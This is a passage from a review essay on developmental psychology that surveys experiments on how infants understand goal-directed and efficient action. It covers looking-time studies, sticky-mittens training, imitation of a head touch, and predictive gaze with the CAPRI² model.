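In 1998 Csibra and Gergely suggested a way to test between the two interpretations. If infants' reasoning about goals were a form of reasoning about minds, autistic children, who tend to do badly on tests of attributing beliefs, should also fail to make sense of the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely expected these children to have no trouble with it. In 2003 Csibra cited studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes much as other people do. This supports the idea that people can understand goals without attributing beliefs, although the evidence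 about one-year-olds is indirect.

### Objections to the 1995 experiment

The small circle moved by itself, and in 1990 the psychologist David Premack had proposed that infants treat anything self-propelled as acting intentionally. Several theories of infant development adopted this idea, and it was one of the hypotheses behind the 1995 experiment. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested it in *Goal attribution without agency cues*. Nine-month-olds, like 12-month-olds, looked longer at the needless jump, but six-month-olds did not. The researchers then removed every sign that the shape was alive or self-propelled, leaving only the information needed to judge whether its path was efficient. Nine- and 12-month-olds still attributed a goal to it.

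Gergely and Csibra later found that 12-month-olds more readily attributed goals to shapes that seemed to move by themselves than to shapes that another object had launched. But infants can attribute goals without such signs of life, which counts against the idea that they first recognise an agent by its looks or motion and only then apply what they know about people. Csibra suggests that infants may take something to be an agent because it adjusts its movements to its surroundings.

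David Premack and Ann James Premack had a different objection to the 1995 conclusion. They thought infants could have responded as they did by expecting an appropriate change of action when the situation changed, without any principle of rationality. Gergely and Csibra replied in 1997 that this was "a somewhat imprecise restatement" of their own view. They added that the Premacks' preferred test of goal attribution was itself open to simpler explanations.

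Their reply is partly convincing, because judging an action "appropriate" requires a standard. Once the block is gone, the circle could change its action by jumping half as high, zigzagging along the ground or going straight. If only the straight path is appropriate, that is presumably because it is the efficient one. But the infants in the 1995 experiment never saw a half-height jump or a zigzag, so the experiment could not show whether they expected the *most* efficient action or would have accepted any sensible change.

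The psychologist Paul Harris raised a narrower objection to Gergely. In all these films the efficient action was also the shortest path, so infants might simply expect agents to take short paths. Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues responded with an experiment in which the shortest path took more effort than a longer one. A rectangle crawled like a worm toward a circle on the far side of a wall, through a gap straight ahead of it. Sometimes the gap was wide, and sometimes it was so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. In the test, the wall had a narrow gap straight ahead and a wide one further down. Twelve-month-olds who had seen the rectangle squeeze only when it had no other way through looked longer when it squeezed again than when it took the longer, easier route. They had evidently expected it to save effort even if it had to travel further.

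A control group had seen the rectangle squeeze through the gap even though part of the wall was missing and it could have gone round. These infants instead looked longer at the easy detour. Gergely suggests that the infants may have concluded that this rectangle likes short paths or squeezing, or assumed that it had a good reason for squeezing that they had missed.

### How much effort counts as too much

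The squeezing experiment does not rule out that infants might be using a few rough rules, such as that agents cannot pass through solid things and otherwise move straight toward what they want. These rules are enough to predict the right action when the barrier is removed, but not to distinguish an efficient jump from a wasteful one when a barrier is still there. Liu and Spelke tested whether six-month-olds, the age group that had failed in 1999, could make this distinction.

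The agent was a red ball with eyes and a smile. As it moved toward a blue cone, a barrier fell in its way, and it backed up and jumped over. During habituation the barriers were 6, 5 or 3 units high, and the jumps were 9.5, 8.5 or 6.5 units high, respectively. The test barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball jumped either to a new height of 4.5 units or to the familiar 9.5. Twenty infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. Both paths were curved and both cleared the barrier, so an expectation of straight paths cannot explain the difference.

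In a second experiment, the barriers fell beyond the cone, where they blocked nothing. Another twenty infants looked about equally at the high and low jumps (11.2 and 12.8 seconds), so infants do not simply like high jumps. The difference between the two experiments is less secure than either result, because it was statistically significant with all forty infants (p = 0.042) but not after Liu and Spelke excluded one infant with an unusually large influence on it (p = 0.081).

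Infants in the first experiment could have relied on a simpler rule. Every sensible jump was exactly 3.5 units higher than its barrier, and they could have learned this relation during habituation without any idea of effort. In a third experiment, infants first watched the ball make its pointless jumps with the barrier beyond the cone. A barrier stood in the ball's way only in the test. These infants could not have learned how jumps relate to barriers, and they had only seen this ball waste effort. They still looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds compared with 10.2.

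Liu and Spelke conclude that infants generally assume agents act efficiently, and give up this assumption only for the particular setting in which an agent has violated it. This is reasonable, but it does not fit easily with Gergely's explanation of the 1995 control group. Those infants had also seen needless jumps, but they seemed to expect nothing in particular when the scene changed. The infants who had watched needless squeezing expected more of it, while Liu and Spelke's infants expected the ball to become efficient. The results may differ because of the infants' ages, whether the test introduced a new obstacle, or other differences between the experiments. The rationality principle does not by itself predict what an infant will expect of an agent that has already wasted effort.

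Liu and Spelke also acknowledge that infants might judge an action's efficiency only by how long or indirect its path is. Such infants would be comparing amounts rather than just following a rule about straight lines, but they would not yet have a general notion of effort.

### Hidden goals and hidden obstacles

An observer who uses the rationality principle to predict actions should also be able to use it to infer a goal from an action or an obstacle from a detour. An infant who has only learned what agents do when barriers disappear should not be able to make these inferences. Csibra, Biró and colleagues (2003) tested for both inferences in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*.

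The researchers used a chase to test whether infants infer a goal they never see achieved. A small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers and left the screen. A big ball followed, but it was too big for the gap, so it went around the barriers and left in the same direction. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. In one test, the researchers widened the gap, and 12-month-olds looked longer when the big ball still went around the barriers than when it followed the small ball through. In another test, they revealed the part of the scene where the balls had gone. The small ball stopped, and the big ball either stopped beside it or went past and left. Infants looked longer when it went past, as if they had expected it to catch the small ball.

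Wagner and Carey (2005) were not convinced that this second test showed an inference about goals, because going past might be the more interesting ending. In *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, they repeated the test, controlling the total amount of motion, and added a condition in which the film did not begin with a chase. Csibra counts their work as a replication.

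Csibra, Biró and colleagues used the jumping ball again to test whether infants infer an obstacle they can't see. This time a screen hid the part of the scene that the ball jumped over. When the screen lifted, there was either a block behind it or nothing. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when there was nothing. The empty floor was physically possible and visually dull, and it was odd only because it left the jump without a purpose. This makes the result one of the hardest in the animated-shape studies to explain by what infants find interesting to look at.

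Nine-month-olds did not show these effects, although infants that age already look longer at a needless jump when they can see everything relevant. Inferring something unseen may be harder for infants than judging an action in full view, even if they use the same principle for both.

### Expecting the same goal and expecting an efficient path

Other experiments concern which object a person is trying to get. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a hand reaching for and grasping one of two toys. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) describe the procedure in their review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*. The hand grasped the same toy repeatedly until the infants habituated, and then the experimenter swapped the toys' positions. The hand now reached either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path to the other toy. Infants looked longer when it grasped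 the other toy. They had apparently understood the reach as directed at the toy rather than the place.

Researchers have since used the same design in many experiments. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) mention versions in which the hand picks up the toy, and others in which a whole agent travels to the object instead of reaching for it. Three-month-olds mostly don't show this expectation without special training. Young infants also often fail to extend it to an unfamiliar touch, but Király and colleagues (2003) found that they attributed a goal to an unfamiliar hand action if it had a noticeable effect on the object.

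Woodward's task tests whether infants expect a goal to stay the same. It doesn't test whether they expect efficiency, because both reaches in the test are equally direct. In the film of the jumping circle, the goal stays the same and only the efficiency of the path varies. An infant could have either expectation without the other. She might know that the man in the kitchen always goes for the fridge but not expect him to take the short way round the chair, or she might expect short routes from everyone but forget from one day to the next what each person tends to want. Csibra also points out that infants could pass Woodward's task just by linking a hand with the toy it ends up holding, without understanding that the hand reached out *in order to* get the toy.

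Woodward and Jessica Sommerville combined the two questions in an experiment with 12-month-olds in 2000. A hand touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy, than when it touched the other box. They had understood that the hand touched the box to get the toy inside. When the toys had been in front of the boxes during habituation, opening a box served no purpose, and infants formed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch. So infants saw the touch as aimed at the toy only when touching the box was a sensible way to get it.

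### What a goal is worth to an agent

Suppose the man in the kitchen will walk round a chair to get to the fridge but will not climb over a table for it. When the phone rings, he does climb over the table. Most people would conclude that he cares more about the phone. They have to combine knowledge of what he wants with knowledge of how much effort each action takes, which Woodward's task and the jumping-circle experiment test separately.

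Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants do this in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. They start from the assumption that agents choose the action with the highest utility, which they define as

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A),

where R(S) is the reward of reaching the goal state S and C(A) is the cost of the action A. A goal worth 5 that costs 3 to reach has a utility of 2. A goal worth 1 that costs 2 has a utility of −1, and the agent should leave it alone. An observer who sees which costs an agent accepts and which it refuses can work backwards to the rewards.

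In their films an agent met two other characters, one at a time. To reach one of them, here called the square, it jumped over a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the other, the triangle, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. If the agent acts only when the reward exceeds the cost, then

C(low) < R(square) < C(medium) < R(triangle) < C(high),

so the triangle must be worth more to it. In the test the agent stood on flat ground, halfway between the two, and went to one of them. An infant who had drawn the inference should be surprised if it chose the square.

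Liu, Ullman and colleagues ran three experiments with 80 infants in all, changing the kind of obstacle each time. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| Obstacle | Infants | Agent chose the square | Agent chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to jump over | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps to climb | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Gaps to jump across | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 | 21.6 |

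In all three experiments, the infants looked longer when the agent chose the character it had worked less hard to reach. The researchers had predicted the direction of this difference for the ramps and gaps but not for the barriers, and they preregistered the gap experiment. The ramp and gap results are therefore better evidence than the barrier result alone.

Most of the design is meant to rule out simpler explanations. The agent reached the two characters equally often, so infants could not have judged by how often it went to each. It made the same pleased sound before every success and the same neutral sound before every refusal. All the jumps over barriers took the same time, but higher jumps also covered more distance and were faster, so the researchers turned to ramps, where they could control for distance and speed. The agent still had to go higher on the ramps to reach the triangle.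 The jumps across gaps all had the same height and duration and differed only in width and speed, so no single visible feature distinguished the more effortful actions in all three experiments.

To expect the agent to go to the triangle when there were no obstacles, an infant would need some idea that agents go to more trouble for things they value. Noticing only that the triangle always appeared with larger obstacles would give her no reason to expect this.

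The researchers leave open what the infants counted as trouble. The infants may have thought of effort as something an agent feels, or of work in the physical sense, as force applied over a distance. Before the gap experiment, they saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, so they may have been thinking of danger.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues propose that infants have a model of how agents plan, which they run backwards to infer what an agent values and then forwards to predict its next choice. In a comparison of computer models, only one that represented cost and reward in abstract terms could reproduce both these results and those of several earlier experiments. This supports the idea that infants use some kind of planner, but it doesn't show that the same planner guides their own movements. Ten-month-olds cannot leap over trenches, but they have lifted their arms against gravity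 and struggled to keep their balance, and the researchers accept that such experience might have taught them about costs.

### Impossible arms and shared work

More direct evidence on this question comes from a 2008 study in which Southgate, Johnson and Csibra showed infants of six to eight months an arm that could bend in places where human arms have no joints. The infants treated its movements as directed at a goal as long as the movements were efficient, even when no real arm could have made them. Infants cannot have learned this by moving their own arms or by watching other people move theirs. Robson and Kuhlmeier mention the study alongside infants' attribution of goals to boxes and other non-human agents, and conclude that being able to perform an action is not strictly necessary for seeing a goal in it.

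Defenders of simulation can still argue that the match between observer and agent need not be exact. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe Southgate's proposal that infants first identify the goal from other cues, then use their motor system to work out how it might be reached with whatever movements they know. On this view, simulation helps infants predict an action once they have recognised its goal by other means.

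Simulating a single body is also of limited help when two agents share a task, because the observer has to add up the effort of both. Mascaro and Csibra showed 14-month-olds two animated agents passing a ball along. A cone pushed the ball through a gap in a wall, and a cylinder on the other side took it and put it on a stack. One group of 16 infants saw one of the agents make a detour that was either necessary or pointless. They looked at the pointless detour for 15.4 seconds and at the necessary one for 9.8 seconds.

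Another 16 infants saw films in which each agent took the best route to the gap that the cone had chosen. In one film, choosing a different gap would have shortened the pair's total distance. Infants looked longer at this film, for 9.9 seconds versus 6.8 for the other. The agents moved identically in both films, which differed only in which barrier the researchers had removed. To notice the inefficiency, infants had to consider how the cone's choice affected the cylinder. Results with younger infants were inconclusive.

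However, infants do not always expect agents to minimize effort when they work together. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds two agents who had to clear blocks to reach some apples. The researchers skipped the usual habituation phase to test what infants expect without preparation. When the agents worked separately on either route, infants looked longer if the agents took the route that needed three pushes each rather than one (10.3 seconds against 8.1). In a second study, the harder route had one large block that the agents could push together. Infants then looked longer when the agents took the easier route and worked separately (7.5 seconds against 6.0).

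The utility account could still hold if infants treat working together as a reward in itself, but an observer who can add a reward wherever agents work harder than necessary can explain away any wasted effort. Vizmathy and colleagues partly tested this explanation in a third study, where both routes required cooperation. Any reward for working together was therefore the same on each route, and infants who were comparing effort should have expected the agents to take the easier one. The infants showed no preference. The difference between two pushes and three may have been too small to notice, or 14-month-olds may expect agents to cooperate whenever they can, without calculating the effort involved.

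## Experiments on infants' own motor experience and on imitation

Most of the infants in the looking-time experiments were at least six months old and had been reaching for toys for weeks. They might expect other people to move efficiently because they have learned from their own reaching that a direct reach is easier. Prereaching infants of about three months, who can bat at a toy but cannot yet pick it up, provide a stricter test. They should have no expectation about a hand's route to a toy if they understand actions only through their own motor system, but they could expect an efficient reach if they apply the rationality principle and can tell what the reach is for.

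Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-Person Action Experience Reveals Sensitivity to Action Efficiency in Prereaching Infants*, distinguish two versions of the motor view. In the first, called motor resonance, seeing an action activates the motor plan that the observer would use to perform it, and the plan brings to mind its usual effect. In the second, infants get the concept of a goal from their own actions, by finding that they can get what they want by moving and that they have to go around obstacles. On either version, infants should understand more kinds of action as they learn to perform them.

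### Training with sticky mittens

Infants who reach more skilfully tend to be better at recognising what other people are reaching for, but this correlation does not show that one ability causes the other. Researchers therefore give infants experience they would not otherwise have. Needham and colleagues devised the usual method, in which infants wear Velcro mittens and play with Velcro-covered toys. A toy sticks when the mitten touches it, so an infant who can only swat at it can still lift it.

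Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) used sticky mittens to test whether acting changes how infants see other people's actions. According to *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), they gave three-month-olds 200 seconds of training with a ball and a teddy bear. Half the infants trained before Woodward's task and half trained after it. In the task, a hand reaches repeatedly for one of two toys, and the toys then change places. Only the infants who had trained first looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy. Gerson and Woodward later replicated this result and found that infants who only watched someone else handle the toys did not benefit.

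Because Woodward's task does not test efficiency, Skerry and colleagues combined the mittens with a version of the vanishing-barrier film. Twenty infants played for three minutes in sticky mittens, twenty played with the same toys in mittens without Velcro, and twenty had no training. All sixty then watched a person in a mitten reach in an arc over a barrier to fetch a ball. Once the barrier was gone, the person reached either in the same arc or in a straight line. The infants who had worn sticky mittens looked longer at the arc (p = 0.015). The other two groups showed no reliable preference, and if anything looked longer at the straight reach, which was new to them.

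Another 52 infants all trained with sticky mittens. For half of them, the barrier in the first film stood beyond the ball, so the person had no reason to reach in an arc. These infants looked equally long at the two test reaches, while the other half again looked longer at the arc. So the training had not simply made arcs look odd to infants who had been reaching straight.

The training is unlikely to have taught infants to expect efficiency, because it involved no barriers, the infants never had to change their path, and the arc they saw did not match the movements they had just made. Skerry and colleagues conclude that the training helped the infants recognise the goal, and that the infants then applied an expectation of efficiency they already had. Similarly, someone who does not know that the man in the kitchen wants to get to the fridge cannot tell whether he is taking the long way round.

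This explains the trained infants' behavior well, but the untrained infants failed, as motor accounts predict. Three-month-olds have also been moving their arms since before birth. Skerry and colleagues grant that infants might have learned something about efficiency from those movements, but doubt that such a limited range of movements could have taught them enough.

### Infants who needed no training

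Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, suspected that the act of picking something up puzzled the untrained infants. Whether a hand can lift a ball depends on its grip strength and the ball's weight, neither of which is visible. Sticky mittens make lifting simpler, because touching the object is enough to move it. If infants could see that a touch had an effect, perhaps they would need no training.

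They tested 152 untrained three-month-olds in five experiments, again removing a barrier and comparing an arced reach with a straight one. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| What the infants saw | Infants | Arced reach | Straight reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| A bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| A gloved hand touches the ball, which lights up | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
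| The same, but the barrier was never in the way | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| The hand stops short of the ball, which then lights up | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Touch, repeated with new infants | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Stopping short, repeated with new infants | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

When the hand was bare, infants looked longer at the arced reach (p = 0.043), but the bare-hand and gloved-hand results did not differ reliably. The light had a clearer effect. Infants looked longer at the arc when the ball lit up and made a soft sound at the touch of a fingertip, but not when the fingers stopped two centimetres above the ball and it lit up half a second later. The last two rows come from a preregistered replication in which none of the researchers knew which films an infant was watching.

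The arm moved in almost the same way whether or not it touched the ball, so a theory that relies on matching other people's movements to one's own doesn't easily explain why a difference of two centimetres and half a second should matter. A defender of the motor view could reply that three-month-olds do touch things, if clumsily, so touching is closer to their own abilities than lifting. The results show that infants can respond to the path of a reach before they can pick things up or reach round obstacles, but don't rule out that they have learned something from their own movements.

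Liu and colleagues raise another doubt, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer. The infants may have looked longer at the arc because an object had vanished from the path of a familiar movement, not because they expected the hand to go straight. This response would require them to notice what stands in a hand's way, but not to expect the most efficient reach. Six-month-olds distinguish a needlessly high jump from a low one while a barrier is still present, but Liu and colleagues knew of no comparable evidence from three-month-olds.

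Woo and colleagues tested another possible reason why untrained infants fail Woodward's task: the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, so an infant cannot tell whether the person wants the toy or the place. Having seen more reaching, older infants may assume that the person wants the toy. When Woo and colleagues ran the standard task with toys that changed colour on contact, three-month-olds looked for 22.0 seconds at each kind of test reach.

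The next experiments removed the ambiguity. Some infants watched a man reach for the same toy in two different places. When the toy appeared in a third place, they looked longer if he reached for a different toy (13.2 seconds against 9.5). Other infants watched him reach to one place for two different toys, and they looked longer if he then reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds against 7.3). The second result held when the man sat in a new position and had to reach along a new path.

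In the last experiment, the man looked away and let his arm drop so that the back of his hand landed on the toy. The toys changed colour as before, but the infants formed no expectation, so they had evidently been following more than where the hand touched the toy. Woo and colleagues changed the man's gaze, his control of the arm and the way his hand landed all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Still, infants who cannot reach for things seem to already take other people's reaches to have goals, and to be open to learning what those goals are.

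These experiments used small groups, so Liu and Almeida's *Knowing before doing* (2022) pooled the original data from 650 infants across 30 conditions in eight papers. Training had weaker effects than two features of the films: whether the action visibly changed something on contact, and whether it gave clear evidence of the person's goal.

The pooled result is less certain for efficiency than for goals. All the data on efficiency came from two studies, one by Skerry and colleagues and one by Liu, Brooks and Spelke, which share a laboratory and a senior author. In one statistical model, seeing an effect on contact added about 2.2 seconds to infants' preference for the inefficient reach, and training added about 1.8 seconds. When Liu and Almeida accounted for design choices shared by experiments in the same paper, the estimates barely changed, but their uncertainty intervals widened to include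 zero. The simpler model fitted the data better, but two papers are too few to settle whether contact matters more than training.

### What infants learn from training

If sticky mittens work by improving motor skill, infants who wear them should become better at reaching. The evidence for this is weak. In Needham's original study, infants who trained for ten minutes a day over two weeks made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five by untrained infants. Later results disagreed, and van den Berg and Gredebäck found in their 2020 review that the studies were too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) tested 96 Swedish three-month-olds and found that two weeks of training did not make reaching more successful.

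The effects on how infants see other people's actions are more consistent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found them, although one is the 2019 study by Liu, Brooks and Spelke, which did not train infants. Most of these effects followed a single session of a few minutes. It seems unlikely that three minutes of play gives infants a motor skill that two weeks of play does not, so they probably learn something else.

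Training with sticky mittens may teach infants what hands do to objects. Infants in plain mittens handled the same toys, but the toys did not stick to their hands. Skerry and colleagues think the sticky mittens may have taught infants that a hand can carry an object away, which they needed to know to see the reach as a way of getting the ball. Training might also teach infants that people often want objects, or draw their attention to whatever a hand is approaching.

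Infants also learn something rather narrow from this training. Afterwards, they attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same kind of mitten and reaches for the same toys. If the training gave them the general idea of a goal, they ought to apply it more widely.

Juvrud and Gredebäck propose an account closer to the motor view. Infants may discover efficiency by noticing how far their own wavering reaches stray from a straight line, a process that could begin in the womb. Van den Berg and Gredebäck think current data can't easily distinguish this account from one in which the expectation of efficiency comes first. Gerson and Woodward's finding that watching is not enough also suggests that acting contributes something. In 2026 Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff allowed that the benefit may come from the conceptual, statistical or causal information infants gain by acting, rather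 than from motor experience itself. This concession is notable because Meltzoff is known for the "Like-Me" hypothesis, which holds that infants understand others by mapping them onto themselves.

Training older infants to use a tool gives similar results. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, spent about three and a half minutes teaching nine-month-olds to pull in a toy with a cane. The infants also watched an experimenter place the crook of a cane around one of two toys and then chose a toy themselves. Forty infants who trained before this test chose the experimenter's toy 63% of the time, while forty who had not yet trained chose it 52% of the time, about chance.

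Among infants who had not yet trained, those whose parents reported more skill at tasks such as pulling a string to get a toy were more likely to pick the experimenter's toy. General motor skill made no difference. Training helped the less skilled infants most, but those who became better at using the cane did not understand the experimenter's action any better. Chung and colleagues point out that every infant received the toy at the end of each training trial, even after failing to pull it in. The infants may therefore have learned what a cane is for without learning to use it well. Because the study tested infants' understanding of goals and not of efficiency, it cannot show where the rationality principle comes from.

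### Copying a head touch

Imitation studies can test how infants interpret an action without measuring looking time. In 1988 Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light panel with his forehead. A week later, nearly 70% of them did the same. This was hard to reconcile with the rationality principle, because pressing the panel with a hand would have been much easier.

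Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) suggested that infants copied the adult's head touch because she could have used her hands and chose not to. In their version of the experiment, she either left her hands free or said that she was cold and used them to hold a blanket around her. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands copied the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. Infants in both groups also used their hands. Gergely and his colleagues argued that infants who saw the adult's hands free inferred that the head touch must have some advantage. They argued that when her hands were occupied, using her forehead was efficient for her, but the infants had free hands and no need to copy her.

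This inference goes beyond what infants seem to do in the looking-time experiments. Infants who watched a circle jump for no reason formed no expectation about what it would do next, and apparently did not conclude that jumping had a hidden benefit. The rationality principle alone does not determine when an observer should look for a hidden reason and when she should give up on finding a goal.

Paulus and colleagues explained the difference by motor resonance. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head puts her hands on the table for balance. The adult with free hands did so too, but the adult in the blanket did not, so only the first adult's movement matched one that the infants could make. To separate the explanations, Paulus and colleagues had the adult rest each hand on a ball on the table, which occupied her hands but kept her posture similar to the infants'. Many infants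 copied her. Fewer did when she held her empty hands in the air. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, report that in a later experiment Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without leaning on their hands, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, objected that there were other explanations for such results.

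One such explanation is that infants were looking at the blanket. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, noted that the unusual sight of an adult wrapped up to the neck could distract infants from what she does with her head. They tested 58 infants. In the two original conditions, 71% copied the adult with free hands and 29% copied the one in the blanket. In a third condition, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute play session, so infants were used to it before she touched the lamp, and 73% copied her. The rationality principle predicts a low rate in this condition because her hands were just as busy, and motor resonance predicts a low rate because her posture did not match the infants' own.

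Beisert and colleagues conclude that their findings rule out the rational explanation, but a single condition with 15 infants is too little evidence for that. During the play session, the adult had also kicked a ball instead of throwing it, so infants may have taken the head touch as part of the same game. The attempt to create a distraction was less successful. When the adult's hands were free but two red smileys stood on the table, 53% of infants copied her, which did not differ reliably from either of the original conditions. If the attention account is right, the head touch is evidence for neither the rationality principle nor simulation.

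Zmyj and colleagues had earlier found a result that fits the rational explanation better. Twelve-month-olds ignored whether a blanket covered the adult's hands, but copied selectively when the experimenters tied her hands to the table. The tied hands were roughly where infants would put their own, so motor resonance should have led the infants to copy her. However, an adult whose hands are tied to a table is at least as distracting as one in a blanket, so distraction could also explain the result.

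Infants do not always imitate differently when the adult's hands are free than when they are occupied. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children aged about 13 to 16 months, some in a laboratory and others at home or in day care. Nearly half copied the head touch after a delay, with no significant difference between those who could see the adult's hands and those who could not. Only ten children in the laboratory group could see her hands, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The adult also gave no hint that she was cold, which may have made it less clear why she was holding the blanket. However, Paulus and colleagues left out the same cue and still found a difference between free and occupied hands.

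Király, Csibra and Gergely replicated the original result in 2013, but found it much weaker when the adult did not look at or speak to the infant. They now proposed that infants copy an odd method partly because someone seems to be teaching it to them. The demonstrator's language may matter as well. Altınok, Király and Gergely report in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* that 14-month-olds copied the head touch selectively when the person in a video spoke their language. A follow-up with slightly older infants reproduced this only when the demonstration was again on video.

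No single explanation accounts for all these results, and several may be partly right. An infant could recognize that a head touch is inefficient and still copy it because a friendly adult seemed to be showing her how the lamp works. She could also fail to copy it because she was looking at the blanket. Copying is therefore a much less direct measure of what infants expect than how long they look at a hand that takes a needless detour.

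## Eye movements and perceptual errors during action observation

Looking time also has a drawback, because it measures a reaction to something that has already happened. An infant who stares at a needless jump may have expected a straight path, or she may have expected nothing and found the jump odd when she saw it. Predictive gaze, in which the eyes move to the place where an action will end before the action gets there, can reveal a prediction while the action is still going on. If the woman in the kitchen doorway looks at the fridge handle while the man's hand is still moving toward it, she seems to have predicted where the hand will go. The measure doesn't require speech, so researchers can use it with adults, infants and apes.

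### Looking ahead of a moving hand

An eye tracker records where on a screen the viewer is looking. Researchers mark out an area around the goal and compare when the viewer's gaze and the actor's hand enter it. Gaze counts as predictive if it arrives before the hand, and as tracking or reacting if it arrives with the hand or after it. In some experiments the hand passes behind a barrier on its way to one of two objects, and researchers record which object the viewer looks at before the hand reappears.

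Gredebäck and Falck-Ytter (2015), in *Eye Movements During Action Observation*, credit Flanagan and Johansson with discovering in 2003 that adults look ahead when they watch other people act. People stacking blocks look at where they will grasp a block, and then at where they will put it, before their hand arrives. According to the Flanagan Lab's *gaze behaviour during action observation*, people watching someone else stack blocks moved their eyes in the same way. When the blocks moved without a visible hand, viewers' eyes often followed them instead. Flanagan and Johansson concluded that observers run the same eye movement programs as when they act, and took this as evidence of motor resonance.

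If motor resonance drives these eye movements, infants should not look ahead of an action until they can perform it. Falck-Ytter, Gredebäck and von Hofsten (2006) tested this in *Infants predict other people's action goals*. They showed eleven adults, eleven 12-month-olds and eleven 6-month-olds a film of a hand moving three toys into a bucket, an action infants learn at around seven to nine months. Each participant saw it nine times. On average, the adults and 12-month-olds looked at the bucket before the hand got there, and the 6-month-olds looked at it afterwards. Other adults and 12-month-olds, who saw the toys travel along the same path with no hand, did not look ahead.

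Falck-Ytter and colleagues took both results to support a motor account based on mirror neurons. They also reported no support for the teleological stance, which they think implies that 12-month-olds should see self-moving toys as heading for a goal. The second conclusion is too strong. Csibra suggests that infants recognise an agent by how it adjusts to its surroundings, and these toys took the same path every time, so infants may not have seen them as agents. An infant might also take a toy to be heading for the bucket and still follow it with her eyes instead of looking ahead to the bucket.

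The age difference also has other explanations. Twelve-month-olds have watched many more people put things into containers than 6-month-olds have. Melzel, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues (2024), in *The development of children's and adults' use of kinematic cues*, suggest that the older infants may have learned that a hand usually keeps going in the direction it started. They could then have looked in that direction until they reached something interesting, such as the bucket, which was bright red with a smiling face. The bucket's appearance can't be the whole explanation, because when the toys moved by themselves, infants didn't look at the bucket before the toys arrived.

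Repetition may also have helped the infants look ahead. With the first toy in each showing, the 12-month-olds' gaze reached the bucket 18 milliseconds after the hand, but with the second it arrived 334 milliseconds before the hand. Southgate, Johnson and colleagues note in *Motor System Activation Reveals Infants' On-Line Prediction of Others' Goals* that the infants may have predicted only a path they had seen repeatedly, not its outcome. But if the infants were slowly learning the path, their lead over the hand should have grown across the nine showings, and it did not.

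Eshuis, Coventry and Vulchanova had raised this doubt in 2009, arguing that goals, not the mirror neuron system, drive predictive gaze. They reported that viewers looked ahead even without a human hand if other cues marked the goal. Evidence that stimulating the motor cortex slows adults' predictive gaze counts against their view.

### Mechanical claws and a model of learned events

Infants also eventually look at the object a mechanical claw is reaching for before the claw gets there. Theuer, Koch and colleagues (2024) brought together several experiments in which a hand or a claw grasped an object in *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*. The table gives the approximate age at which infants' gaze became predictive. Some later attempts to replicate findings of this kind have failed.

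| What grasps the object | It then lifts the object | It stops on touching the object |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand | 7 months | 11 months |
| Mechanical claw | 11 months | 18 months |

Infants do not have claws, so a strict motor account cannot easily explain the result in the second row. On a looser account, infants could learn about claws by using spoons and sticks. Neither account obviously explains why infants start looking ahead several months earlier in development when the action has a visible effect. Similarly, three-month-olds responded to the path of a reach when the hand's touch made a ball light up.

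Theuer and colleagues built a computer model, CAPRI², that reproduces the developmental pattern. It receives the positions and movements of a simulated actor and an object, and learns how four kinds of event begin, unfold and end: the actor reaching for the object, carrying it, moving at random and staying still. At each moment the model estimates which event is under way, then directs its gaze to the actor, the object or elsewhere, choosing the look that should reduce its uncertainty most. Once a reach seems likely, the object becomes a good place to look, because the reach will end there and another event will begin.

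The model also estimates how likely the actor is to be an agent. If a claw lifts an object, the model raises this estimate and treats the claw more like a hand in the next trial. This is how the model explains the earlier predictions for actions with an effect.

CAPRI² controls only its gaze, so it has no reaching system with which to simulate a reach, and it doesn't work out which path would be efficient. It shows that learned regularities could be enough to produce the infants' pattern of gaze, though infants may produce it differently. During training, the researchers gave the model a label for the event it was watching. They also made the actors' shapes increasingly varied to represent infants' growing experience with tools, so the order in which the model mastered hands and claws depends partly on that choice.

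### The shape of a reach

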